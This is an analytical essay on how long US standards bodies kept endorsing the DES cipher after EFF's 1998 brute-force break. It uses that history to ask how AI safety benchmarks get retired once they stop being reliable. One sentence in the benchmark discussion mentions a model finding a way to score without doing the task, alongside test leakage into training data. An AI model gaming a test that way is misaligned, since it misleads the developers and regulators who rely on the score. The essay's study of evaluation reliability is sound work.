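# Why broken standards keep official endorsement: the slow withdrawal of DES and what it predicts for AI safety benchmarks

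## What does it mean to endorse a standard, and to break one?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data, and that banks then adopted too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small civil liberties nonprofit, found the key to a DES message in 56 hours, using a machine that it said had cost less than $250,000. The government withdrew the standard in May 2005, so DES kept some form of official approval for almost seven years after the foundation showed that it could be broken.

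AI safety tests have a similar problem. Developers and governments use published tests to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, but these tests become unreliable over time, for instance when the model has already seen the answers. Somebody then has to notice, say so, and stop relying on the scores. DES is a useful comparison because its maintainer left a dated public record of each step. How good a guide it is to AI tests depends on what endorsing and breaking mean in each field, and the meanings differ more than the shared words suggest.

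### Keys, and why 56 bits were too few

A cipher is a procedure that turns readable text into unreadable text and back again. A key is a number that goes into the procedure with the text, so the same message comes out differently under a different key. DES uses the same key in both directions, so the sender and receiver must both have it and nobody else may. Everything apart from the key is public. The National Bureau of Standards, which issued DES, became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history that William Burr prepared, the bureau required from the start that the algorithm's security rest on the secrecy of the key alone.

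A DES key has 64 binary digits, but eight of them serve only to catch errors. The other 56 can each be 0 or 1, which gives 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has a scrambled message can try the keys one by one until they find the right one. Cryptographers call this exhaustion, or brute force. It works in principle against any cipher of this type. The defence is to have so many keys that the search takes hopelessly long, and each extra binary digit doubles the work.

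The 1998 machine was an ordinary personal computer controlling a large array of custom chips, and EFF put its speed at more than 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, searching every key takes about nine and a half days, and an average search, which ends halfway, takes a little under five. In a bulletin the following February, NIST (1999) correctly noted that the machine had tried only a quarter of the keys before finding the right one, so the average message would take twice as long to break, though that is little reassurance.

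None of this exploited a flaw in the design. Critics in the 1970s had complained that the National Security Agency might have weakened DES on purpose, and that the key was too short. Burr's history rejects the first complaint, since the algorithm held up remarkably well under a quarter of a century of study, but concedes the second. Only the key length failed, because computing got cheaper, which was predictable. A repair was also available. Triple DES applies the same algorithm three times with different keys, for an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. A machine as fast as EFF's would need nearly two quadrillion years to try every 112-bit key.

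### Whom a federal standard binds, and whom it persuades

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. A Federal Information Processing Standard, or FIPS, is a standard for the government's own computer systems. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, NIST develops a standard when industry has no acceptable one, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. DES was FIPS 46, and its last revision was FIPS 46-3.

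NIST describes these standards as "compulsory and binding for federal agencies", but each FIPS has a section on when it applies. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) lists the conditions for DES. The standard applied only if an official had decided that the data needed encryption and the data was not classified, and the agency could choose another NIST-approved algorithm instead. The standard also covered contractors who processed data for the government. Agency heads could grant waivers in exceptional cases until, as NIST explains, a 2002 security law replaced the one that had allowed them.

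Nobody outside government had to use DES, but the standard encouraged private organisations to adopt it where it met their needs, and banks did so widely. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001), a study that NIST commissioned, explains why. In the early 1970s several firms sold encryption equipment that did not work with anyone else's. A shop or bank branch that wanted secure card payments had to buy several systems, and often bought none. DES gave every manufacturer the same algorithm to build. IBM, whose researchers had designed it, charged no royalties on its patents, and NIST tested whether products implemented it correctly. The American National Standards Institute, a private body, adopted the algorithm in 1981, and standards for the financial industry followed. According to a 1993 government report cited in the study, two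 interbank payment networks used DES to protect over 350,000 messages a day, worth one to two trillion dollars.

Official approval was therefore a rule for federal agencies, while for banks it was a signal from a more expert body that the cipher was sound and that other banks would be using it too. Leech and Chinworth list endorsements among the factors that decide which encryption product a buyer chooses. NIST can cancel a rule on a given day, but banks were never under the rule, so NIST could change only the signal they received.

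### Tests of AI models, and official documents about testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one of three benchmarks that NIST used as common examples in its statistical work on test scores.

A safety benchmark is meant to measure harmful behaviour or its absence. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build such benchmarks. The paper defines a safety benchmark as one that measures a system's tendency to behave unsafely, for instance by producing misinformation or hate speech. HarmBench, which the paper cites, measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests.

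Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Scale AI published one such test, DualChem, in October 2026 with CAISSI, NIST's AI centre, to help government agencies judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A high score on these tests is worrying, whereas a high score on a safety benchmark, such as one that measures how well a model refuses harmful requests, is reassuring.

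An evaluation standard is an official document on how to test AI systems, and it may or may not name particular benchmarks. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the work of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to check whether the test still separates the strongest models from one another. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a similar draft in January 2026. The newest standard is also a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, and it is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model with a task, compared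 with, say, an internet search.

These documents have much less force than a FIPS. The network offers guidance, and NIST describes the practices in its January draft as voluntary. University groups and companies publish most benchmarks, and other people start to quote the scores. So "endorsement" of an AI test can mean anything from a government building the test to a developer reporting a result on it. The word needs more care here than it does for DES, where there was one maintainer and one list of approved standards.

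### Defeat, and the three points at which approval weakens

A standard is publicly defeated once published evidence shows that it no longer does its job. When this happened to DES is a matter of judgment. In the public contests that EFF (1999) recounts, a team led by Rocke Verser found a DES key in 96 days in 1997, another group took 41 days in early 1998, and EFF took 56 hours that July. The defeat could be dated to 1997, but NIST's position at that time, as it later recalled in the Federal Register (1999), was that DES, properly used, was still secure enough for many applications.

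That view was defensible. The earlier searches used large numbers of computers connected over the internet. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, said in EFF's announcement that nobody can hide a collaboration on that scale, so nobody can use one to read real secrets. A single machine can be run in secret. The better starting point is therefore July 15, 1998, when the machine's search ended, according to O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998). Counting from 1997 instead would add about a year to each of the delays below.

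The endorsement lag is the time between a standard's public defeat and its maintainer's withdrawal of approval. Approval can weaken in steps, so it makes sense to measure the lag to three points rather than give a single figure.

- **First official warning.** The maintainer says in public that the standard is no longer good enough, but changes nothing about what users may do. In January 1999 NIST wrote that it could "no longer support" DES for many applications. In the draft standard in the same issue of the Federal Register, it "encouraged" agencies with older systems to move to Triple DES. DES itself stayed fully approved.
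- **Restriction.** The maintainer keeps the standard for some uses and ends it for others. Under FIPS 46-3, which came out in October 1999, NIST allowed single DES "for legacy systems only", meaning systems that already ran on it.
- **Withdrawal.** The maintainer takes the standard off the approved list.

For DES the three delays were six months, fifteen months, and six years and ten months. A reader who saw only the second figure would think NIST moved at an ordinary official pace, while one who saw only the third would think it had neglected the problem. The same document renewed the standard and restricted its use, so "NIST reissued a broken cipher" and "NIST told agencies to stop putting it in new systems" describe the same act.

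A withdrawn standard can also remain available. When NIST ended its approval of DES, it promised to keep the text on its website for private organisations that still wanted it, marked as inadequate for federal information (Federal Register, 2005).

For AI benchmarks, some of the three points may never occur. Li and colleagues observe that the field has no settled norms for when to retire or revise a benchmark, and no regular way to signal that one is no longer useful. If a maintainer never announces either step, the lag has no end date, and a table can accurately list it only as ongoing.

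### Protecting data and measuring a model

A cipher fails when an attack on it becomes cheap enough, and the failure affects every user at once. All DES keys have the same length, so a machine that can find one can find any other, including the keys to messages recorded years before. For this reason, NIST advised agencies in 2005 to re-encrypt any stored data they had encrypted with DES. The damage still depends on how DES is used, and NIST's February 1999 bulletin pointed out that a search lasting days might not seriously threaten information that quickly loses its value. But nobody disputed the break itself, because EFF had found the key and anyone could check it.

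A benchmark is meant to give people accurate information about a model, not to keep out an attacker. It fails when its score no longer provides that information, which can happen because every strong model gets nearly full marks, the questions leaked into training data, or a model found a way to score without doing the task. The evidence for such a failure is usually a matter of degree, so people can argue about it for a long time. For example, a test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones. Unlike a broken encryption standard, a failed benchmark doesn't expose data, but it leads people who rely on the score to the wrong conclusion. One developer told Li and colleagues that safety benchmarks could give the makers of models "a false sense" of safety.

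Publication made DES more trusted, but it makes a benchmark less reliable. Outsiders could study everything in DES except the key, which each user could replace. The secret part of a benchmark is its questions, and another developer in the same interviews said that a question is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, because models will soon absorb it. The AI testing programme that NIST started in 2026 likewise scores models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outside researchers cannot study a hidden test the way they studied DES.

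A benchmark starts to go out of date the day it is published, and the developer who worried about sharing questions now estimates an expiry date for each dataset at publication. The rules for DES similarly called for a review every five years, and the government renewed the standard at every review up to 1999.

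## What did NIST do about DES, and when?

The US government issued DES as a standard in 1977 and reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999. Only the 1999 approval came after someone had publicly found a DES key, but critics had objected that the key was too short since the standard was issued. The earlier approvals also set the schedule NIST later followed.

### Four approvals before the break

The original standard, which NIST keeps in its archive, is dated 15 January 1977 and took effect that July. DES had over seventy quadrillion possible keys, and the bureau concluded that finding the right one by trying them was "extremely unlikely in typical threat environments". With help from the government's communications security agencies, it had also determined that DES would give a high level of protection for longer than the normal life of the equipment it ran on. The bureau advised users to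 change their keys often and warned that a search might become more feasible as technology advanced. It therefore planned to review the standard within five years, and to reevaluate it if it learned of a breakthrough in technology or a mathematical weakness.

While DES was still a proposal, the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on how to design a large machine that could recover DES keys by search. According to NIST's later history, the bureau told critics of the short key that the standard was adequate against any practical attack for its expected life. That life was 15 years, ending in 1992.

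The first two reviews changed almost nothing. The government reaffirmed DES in 1983. NIST, then in its last year as the National Bureau of Standards, reissued the text in January 1988 as FIPS 46-1, after a review completed in 1987 (official documents give both years). The changes were editorial, and the "extremely unlikely" sentence stayed unchanged, although computers had become faster over the previous eleven years. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard Fact Sheet*, from about 1990, said that DES would provide "more than adequate security" until at least 1993.

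For the third review, NIST asked for public comments on three options in its *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1992). The title suggests that NIST was leaning towards the first, which was to reaffirm the standard for another five years. The second was to withdraw it, so that NIST would stop supporting DES but organisations could keep using their existing equipment. The third was to revise the rules on how agencies might use DES, for instance by allowing software versions, other approved algorithms, or repeated use of DES in specific applications. Repeated use is the idea behind Triple DES, the eventual repair, so NIST had listed that idea six years before EFF built its machine.

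In December 1993 NIST reaffirmed and revised the standard. *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993), also known as FIPS 46-2, kept the algorithm unchanged and allowed software versions and other approved algorithms. NIST promised to consider more secure alternatives at the next review, in 1998, because the algorithm would then be over twenty years old, and said it might propose one of them as a replacement. Yet the new text still repeated, word for word, the 1977 sentence about how unlikely a successful search was.

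### What it cost to find a key

Cryptographers had disputed that estimate from the start. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper design for a $20 million machine that would recover one DES key a day, according to Richard Clayton of Cambridge University. Michael Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994) described in detail a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener designed it in 1993, the year of the third reaffirmation, and used only mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. In a February 1995 bulletin, NIST still believed that DES "provides adequate security for its intended unclassified applications".

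RSA Laboratories, part of an encryption company, then began offering prizes for finding DES keys, and people started running searches as well as estimating what they would take.

| When | Who | Means | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman | Paper design, $20 million | One day |
| 1993 | Wiener | Paper design, $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1997 | Verser's team | Tens of thousands of networked computers | 96 days |
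| Early 1998 | A second group | Networked computers | 41 days |
| July 1998 | EFF | One machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | EFF and distributed.net | EFF's machine plus a computer network | 22 hours 15 minutes |

NIST's history gives the length of the 1997 search as about five months, perhaps because it counts from the start of the contest. The times in the last four rows depend partly on luck, because a search ends when it reaches the right key, so the rate at which a search tests keys is a better measure of its power.

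EFF's machine found the right key at 5:10 pm on 15 July 1998, according to O'Reilly's announcement of EFF's book. In 56 hours it had tried a quarter of the 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, or about 90 billion keys a second. An average search covers half the keys and would take 112 hours at that speed, in line with NIST's estimate. The website of Rambus, a chip company, gives a slightly higher speed of more than 92 billion keys a second, from over 37,000 search units working in parallel. At that speed an average search would take about 109 hours, or the four and a half days given in NIST's history.

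Sources disagree more about the price. EFF and the Rambus account put the whole project at under $250,000, while NIST's history gives about $130,000, which may cover only the hardware. According to the Rambus account, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

*The Current State of DES* (1998), in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, pointed out that cryptographers had been calling a 56-bit key too short for years, and called the old cost predictions "dead-on". The predictions were at least close. If speed rises in proportion to spending, a $250,000 machine would have found a key every 80 days with Diffie and Hellman's design, and every 14 hours with Wiener's. EFF's machine needed 112 hours, eight times as long as Wiener's figures imply, but it was a first attempt by a small nonprofit. An organisation with more money could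 presumably have built a faster machine, and earlier.

### From "adequate" to "can no longer support"

On 2 January 1997, before anyone had won the first contest, NIST announced that it would develop the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to succeed DES. Two years later, it explained in the Federal Register that it had known the security life of DES "was nearing an end". But it expected a new cipher to take years, and it had to tell agencies what to do with DES until then.

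Its advice after the 1997 search was mild: DES was still adequate for many applications, and agencies that needed more could use Triple DES.

NIST first responded to EFF's machine two months after the break, in the September bulletin *Cryptography Standards and Infrastructures for the Twenty-First Century* (1998). NIST described the machine's 27 circuit boards, each with 64 chips, and conceded that a single determined attacker could apparently build something similar. It told organisations that they "may wish to consider" moving to Triple DES. NIST was still working out its next steps with other organisations. One option was to recommend repeated DES for highly sensitive data and for data that had to stay confidential for a long time, which would have left single DES in place for everything else.

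By January NIST had gone further, writing in *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) that it "can no longer support the use of the DES for many applications". It told agencies to use Triple DES in new systems and to plan to move existing ones to it, starting with the most critical. The next month, NIST repeated all this for a wider audience in *Enhancements To Data Encryption And Digital Signature Federal Standards* (1999).

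NIST cited the same evidence in September and January, a $250,000 machine that had found a DES key in 56 hours. The firmer wording in January therefore reflects a decision about policy, not a new fact about DES. It was also less of a reversal than it sounds. In 1997 NIST considered DES adequate "for many applications", and in 1999 it could not support DES "for many applications", but both statements could be true at once if they referred to different applications. NIST was still oddly reserved about the break itself. In January, six months after EFF had produced the key, it wrote that "claims have been made" of a hardware attack.

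The search that took less than a day cannot have prompted the change, because NIST had already issued its warning. A NIST official signed the draft notice on 8 January 1999, according to the Federal Register, and it appeared on 15 January. The search came just afterwards. The press release about it, on the project page for EFF's *Cracking DES*, is dated 19 January and describes the search as the "final nail" in the standard's coffin.

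That search could still have affected the final text, because the comment period ran until 15 April and approval came only in October. It seems to have had no effect. The draft restricted single DES to legacy systems, and the final version kept that restriction in nearly the same words. In its approval notice, NIST reported comments from three industry organisations and individuals and from one Canadian government organisation. All four supported the revision and suggested only minor changes. None asked for a deadline or outright withdrawal on the grounds that a key could now be found in less than a day.

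A review of DES was already due in December 1998, five months after EFF's machine appeared. Since 1977 the standard had included a commitment to reevaluate it after any technological breakthrough, but because the scheduled review was so close, we cannot tell from the record whether NIST would have revised the standard early. After the 1997 search, when the next review was further off, NIST gave advice but did not change the standard.

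### What FIPS 46-3 changed

NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999), also known as FIPS 46-3, is marked "Reaffirmed 1999 October 25" on its cover. It lists 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999 as years in which the government reaffirmed the standard. The common account that NIST simply renewed a broken cipher is consistent with these lines but only partly correct.

It leaves out clause 12, which covers how agencies were to implement the standard. In that clause, NIST approved Triple DES and named it the approved algorithm "of choice" for this type of encryption. NIST also restricted single DES to legacy systems and encouraged agencies with such systems to move to Triple DES under a "prudent strategy" that matched the protection to the risk.

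The rule on legacy systems had a second part, which at first sight looks like a loophole. An agency that bought new equipment to support an old system should, where feasible, buy Triple DES products "running in the single DES configuration". This is possible because of the way Triple DES works. In the draft notice NIST gave the formula as:

O = E_K3(D_K2(E_K1(I)))

The device encrypts the input block I using DES encryption (E) with key K1, runs the DES decryption procedure (D) on the result with K2, and encrypts again with K3 to produce the output O. If K2 differs from K1, the middle step scrambles the block further. If all three keys are the same, the middle step undoes the first, and the result is ordinary single DES.

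An agency could therefore buy a Triple DES device, load the same key three times so that it could exchange messages with older machines, and move to full strength later by changing the keys. FIPS 46-3 allowed agencies to buy new equipment to run single DES, but they were to choose Triple DES devices where feasible.

NIST also rewrote its assurances in FIPS 46-3. It removed the "extremely unlikely" sentence, after 22 years, and the claim that DES would protect data for longer than the life of the equipment. It now wrote that a brute-force search "may be feasible", and that it could no longer support single DES for many applications. A smaller edit weakened its commitment to review DES. FIPS 46-2 required NIST to review the protection that the algorithm gave within five years, but in FIPS 46-3 NIST undertook only to review the standard "as appropriate". In practice it kept to roughly the old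 schedule.

NIST barred single DES from new systems but set no date by which agencies had to stop using it in old ones, and the clause did not define a legacy system. NIST "encouraged" agencies to move, at a pace that depended on their own view of the risk. A department that did nothing could remain within the rules for as long as FIPS 46-3 lasted.

Even that did not take effect until 25 March 2000, when, according to the approval notice, FIPS 46-3 superseded FIPS 46-2. The 1993 text, which still described a search like the one by EFF's machine as extremely unlikely, therefore remained in force for twenty months after the machine found its key.

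### Withdrawal, and two more years of use

The Secretary of Commerce approved AES in November 2001, which gave agencies a stronger and faster cipher than DES, but the status of single DES did not change. NIST next took formal action on 26 July 2004, after another scheduled review, when it published *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004). NIST had determined that DES was no longer strong enough to protect federal information. It also noted that FIPS 46-3 "still permits the use of DES" for that purpose, which supports the correct half of the common account.

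The proposal drew more interest than the 1999 draft. NIST reported in the Federal Register (2005) that it had received comments from thirteen private organisations or individuals and two federal bodies. Seven supported withdrawal. Five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised questions about the transition, asked NIST to keep the text available, or asked it to provide for continued use. Three opposed withdrawal because they and others had invested money in DES. NIST withdrew the standard on 19 May 2005, along with two older documents on how to use it.

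NIST withdrew DES 82 months after EFF's search broke it. NIST took six months after the search to publish a draft standard, and a little over nine more to approve it. DES then kept the same formal status for 57 months, from October 1999 until NIST proposed withdrawing it in July 2004. The withdrawal took almost ten more months to go through. Official procedure therefore accounts for about 25 months of the delay, and something else must explain the 57-month gap.

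NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) let federal agencies keep using DES for two years after the withdrawal, in products that had already passed official testing. NIST had stopped issuing new certificates for DES products on 9 February 2005, three months before the withdrawal, although laboratories could finish tests already under contract. DES remained an "Approved security function" during the transition, yet NIST "strongly" recommended against continued use and told agencies that they had to accept the risk themselves. The permission ended on 19 May 2007, and from then on no federal agency could use a product whose only approved cipher was single DES. DES remained in use as a component of Triple DES, which NIST withdrew much later.

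Private users had no such deadline. In a foreword to EFF's book, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES "whatever its shortcomings", and that it would go on "pretending to protect information for decades to come". The claim about decades is hard to assess, but he was right that people would keep using it. The RFC Editor's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, a document for internet engineers, criticizes the fact that many still relied on the cipher more than eight years after EFF's machine.

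The table gives the time from 15 July 1998 to each official step. It leaves out the September 1998 bulletin because NIST did not yet say in it that DES had become inadequate. If the bulletin's phrase "may wish to consider" counts as a warning, the first delay was two months.

| Step | Date | Delay after the break |
|---|---|---|
| First official warning | 15 January 1999 | 6 months |
| Restriction to legacy systems, approved | 25 October 1999 | 15 months |
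| Restriction to legacy systems, in force | 25 March 2000 | 20 months |
| Withdrawal | 19 May 2005 | 6 years 10 months |
| End of the transition period | 19 May 2007 | 8 years 10 months |

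## Why did the endorsement of DES last so long?

Official procedure does not account for the 57 months between October 1999 and July 2004, and NIST's notices gave no reason for leaving its endorsement of single DES in place during that time, so any explanation is partly inference. The most likely one is that organisations with DES equipment did not want to pay to replace it, NIST had already told them to move away from DES, and nobody pressed NIST for a deadline before the next review. The intelligence agencies also played a part, but mostly earlier. Their plans for a cipher that the government could control help explain why no public successor was ready when EFF built its machine.

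The approval of AES in November 2001 divides the 57 months into 25 before it and 32 after. This division helps test the possible causes, because some of them are weaker explanations for the later months, when agencies had a modern cipher to move to.

### Every machine in the chain

The US had about 4,000 cash machines in 1975 and 200,000 in 1997, according to *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study that NIST commissioned. Most of them used DES or, later, Triple DES. Each machine encrypts the customer's PIN, and devices at the bank, the payment processor and the card network re-encrypt it under new keys as they pass it on to the card's issuer. A bank that changed its cipher on its own would therefore have cut itself off from the rest of the network.

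A payments expert told the study's authors that the move from DES to Triple DES affected every one of these devices, because the keys became two or three times as long. The software that connected them needed room for the longer keys, and databases had to hold old and new keys side by side. Upgrades cost between $700 and $2,000 a machine, by a 2008 trade-press estimate. For 200,000 machines that comes to between $140 million and $400 million, before anyone touches the banks' central systems. One large independent supplier of cash machines budgeted $25 million for the work in 2006. (The study dates EFF's machine to 1997, a year early, so it is a better guide to costs than to the order of events.)

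The same interdependence had made DES valuable. Leech and Chinworth estimated that the standard saved retail banks between $345 million and $1.19 billion in 2000 dollars, net of its costs. They assumed that industry would otherwise have taken three to six years longer to agree on a cipher. The estimate covers only savings from 1977 to 1982, and they based it on published data on bank costs because their attempt to survey equipment makers failed.

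There is direct evidence that NIST considered the installed base, though it dates from before DES was broken. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) quotes Raymond Kammer, then NIST's acting director, on the 1993 renewal. Kammer wanted NIST to announce that it would consider alternatives, so that people could comment on "orderly technological transitions". In the meantime, he said, "we need to consider the large installed base of systems" that relied on DES.

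By 2004 this argument was no longer enough to preserve the standard. NIST withdrew it despite the three objections about past investment and despite comments that the market used DES widely and that the entertainment industry relied on it to secure live broadcasts and digital television, according to the Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005).

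The installed base may have slowed NIST, but it did not determine when NIST withdrew DES. If NIST had waited for the banks to finish replacing DES, it would have waited past 2009, when their standards committee was still worried about users who had not switched. The cost figures also come from an industry that never had to follow the standard. NIST gave no comparable figure for federal agencies in its 1999 or 2005 notices, although the agencies certainly had DES to replace. According to Schneier, the Treasury required DES for authenticating electronic funds transfers. In *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, named the Defense Department as one of the largest federal customers.

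### A successor that started late

When EFF's machine found a DES key in July 1998, NIST had no finished cipher to offer agencies as a replacement. Smid (2021), who led the project to develop one at NIST, describes it in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. NIST called for candidates in September 1997 and received 21 submissions by the June 1998 deadline. Fifteen, from ten countries, were complete, and NIST presented them at a conference in August 1998. Cryptographers then attacked the candidates and compared their speed through two more conferences, the last in April 2000.

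NIST had Triple DES, but Smid explains why it did not want that as the long-term answer. Triple DES took about three times the computation of DES, and NIST did not know how cryptographers would view a cipher whose "basic engine could be exhausted". It also thought that only extending the life of a twenty-year-old algorithm would hardly show leadership. These are good reasons to develop AES but not to keep single DES, and in October 1999 NIST considered Triple DES good enough for every new system.

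The wait for AES can therefore explain at most the first 25 of the 57 months. Agencies presumably did not want to upgrade to Triple DES in 2000 and then to AES a few years later. In 1999, NIST tried to remove that worry by saying that it expected AES in 2001 and that the two ciphers would coexist, so an agency that chose Triple DES would not have to rush into a second change.

An administrative obstacle may account for some of the other 32 months. FIPS 46-3 approved both single DES and Triple DES, so withdrawing it would also have removed the standard for the stronger cipher. NIST issued a separate specification for Triple DES in May 2004 and proposed withdrawing FIPS 46-3 two months later. The timing suggests that NIST needed the new specification before it could propose the withdrawal, though it did not say so. But NIST could have ended the permission for single DES at any time by amending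 one clause.

A lack of money probably doesn't explain why AES started so late. NIST spent about $13.6 million on it from 1996 to 2001, in 2017 dollars, according to the annual figures in Leech and colleagues' study. NIST did not pay the outside cryptographers who designed the candidates and did much of the testing.

### Buying rules that made it easy to stay

Federal agencies were supposed to use encryption products that conformed to NIST's security requirements, and NIST ran the programme that checked them. It had validated 28 implementations of DES by January 1987, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and 73 by March 1995, according to Schneier. A new cipher starts with no validated products, so vendors have to build them and get them through testing before agencies can buy them, while products that use the old cipher are already certified.

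This helps explain the two years of further use that NIST allowed after May 2005. It explains much less of the wait before then, because the rules already allowed waivers for hard cases. The head of an agency could waive the 1999 standard if compliance would harm the agency's work, or would cost the agency a lot of money without saving the government as much elsewhere. The agency had to give its reasons in writing, notify Congress and publish a notice. NIST could have barred single DES outright in 1999 and let agencies use waivers for their remaining legacy systems. Instead, it gave general permission to use single DES in those systems, without requiring agencies to justify it.

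A ban might have achieved less than it appears, since Smid says NIST had no power to enforce its standards and several agencies had been slow to adopt DES. Still, published waivers would have shown who was using a broken cipher and why. After Congress ended waivers in 2002, withdrawing DES would have allowed no exceptions, which may have made NIST more cautious and probably made a transition period necessary.

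The advice to buy Triple DES products and run them in single-DES mode made the eventual change cheaper, but no rule required agencies to complete it by loading different keys. An official who counted purchases of these products would have overestimated how far agencies had moved to Triple DES.

### The five-year calendar

Every formal change to DES came out of a scheduled review. Smid writes that in 1993 NIST "was hoping to get another five years out of DES", which was not a foolish hope. The bureau's staff told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1986 that researchers had originally expected the technology to last until the late 1990s. (NIST's own history gives 1992 as the end of the expected life.)

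The reviews also let NIST put off a hard decision with a promise. According to Schneier, the agency said after the 1987 review that it would not certify DES again. In 1993 it certified DES again and promised to consider alternatives at the next review.

DES was next renewed in October 1999, so under the old five-year review cycle another decision was due by October 2004. NIST proposed withdrawing it in July 2004, 57 months after the renewal. The review cycle predicts the length of that gap better than any other cause.

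But NIST did not have to keep to the five-year schedule. FIPS 46-3 no longer required a review every five years, and no rule stopped NIST from ending the permission for DES early. The arrival of AES in late 2001 was an obvious occasion to do so. NIST kept to its habit only because nobody had a strong reason to break it.

### What NIST heard when it asked

Public consultations on a standard tend to attract the people who would have to pay for a change. Smid recalls that organisations with a large installed base usually supported renewing DES unless someone could clearly identify a major weakness. People whose bank details were encrypted with DES had less reason to know about the review.

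The clearest example is the second review. Balenson (1988) summarised the result in *DES IS ALIVE FOR ANOTHER FIVE YEARS!!*, a post to an online cryptography newsgroup, six days after the Secretary of Commerce approved it. The bureau had received 33 comments, 12 of them from federal agencies. Of the 33, 31 supported renewal for another five years. One organisation had no comment but did not object, and the last wanted to limit DES to financial transactions.

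That was a form of restriction, and the bureau had offered a similar option. The case against it, according to Balenson's summary, was that many government agencies and companies would have had no readily available way to protect their unclassified data, and that any action short of full renewal would cast "serious unwarranted doubts" on whether DES was suitable for anything. Balenson wrote before the official notice appeared, and it is unclear from the post whether this argument came from the commenters or from the bureau.

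If users treat any restriction as an admission that the whole standard is unsafe, the maintainer can only approve it fully or withdraw it. Withdrawal looks reckless when no replacement is on sale, so the maintainer approves it fully. This argument had some merit in 1988, because nobody was known to have built a machine that could find a DES key. But it also helped keep the standard unrestricted for another eleven years, and somebody built such a machine in that time.

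| Consultation | Comments | What the commenters wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 33 | 31 for renewal, 1 for limiting DES to financial uses, 1 with no objection to renewal |
| 1999 | 4 | All for the revision that restricted single DES |
| 2004 | 15 | 7 for withdrawal, 5 not opposed but with questions or requests, 3 against |

NIST's *Revision of FIPS 46 1 DES as FIPS 46 2* gives no count of the comments in the 1993 review. NIST analyzed them in a separate document, which people could read at the Commerce Department in Washington.

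Support for DES as it stood was overwhelming in 1987 but had mostly gone by 2004. User resistance is therefore a good explanation for why DES still had full approval when EFF broke it, but it doesn't explain well what happened after 1999. The fear of casting doubt on DES was probably exaggerated by 1999, since none of the four commenters resisted the restriction.

### The NSA's two alternatives

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried to end the endorsement of DES more than a decade before the cipher was publicly broken. The agency had a formal role in the five-year reviews, and a directive from President Reagan let it veto the bureau's decisions on cryptography. According to Schneier, it announced before the second review that it would not recertify DES. It had no evidence that anyone had broken the cipher, but thought it increasingly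 likely that someone soon would. The European Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that the agency was quietly urging banks and businesses to replace DES because it worried about eavesdropping by the Soviet Union and other countries.

The NSA's warning about DES's key length counts against the theory that the agency kept DES in use because it could read the messages. The NSA offered to replace DES with algorithms that it would design and keep secret, available only in tamper-proof chips. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that such algorithms were "easier to control because they are not published". Businesses replied that they used DES extensively and had no adequate alternative, and the National Bureau of Standards renewed it. The NSA was right about the key length, but its proposed replacement would have increased its own control, so users had reason to discount both the warning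 and the replacement.

The second attempt came in April 1993, eight months before the third renewal. The government announced the Clipper chip, which used a classified cipher called SKIPJACK with an 80-bit key. Its key escrow scheme allowed government agents with a court order to recover the key and read the message. Smid writes that some officials may have regarded this as the eventual replacement for DES. Five outside experts examined SKIPJACK and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but their finding changed few minds because critics objected mostly to the escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the escrow protocol.

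In February 1995 the banks' standards committee decided on its own to develop a standard for Triple DES. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *X9 to Develop Triple-DES Standards* (1995) called the decision a "major setback" for the NSA. The Center was an advocacy group that opposed the Clipper scheme, so its triumphant tone is unsurprising, but the committee's decision is a matter of record. NIST adopted Triple DES four years later.

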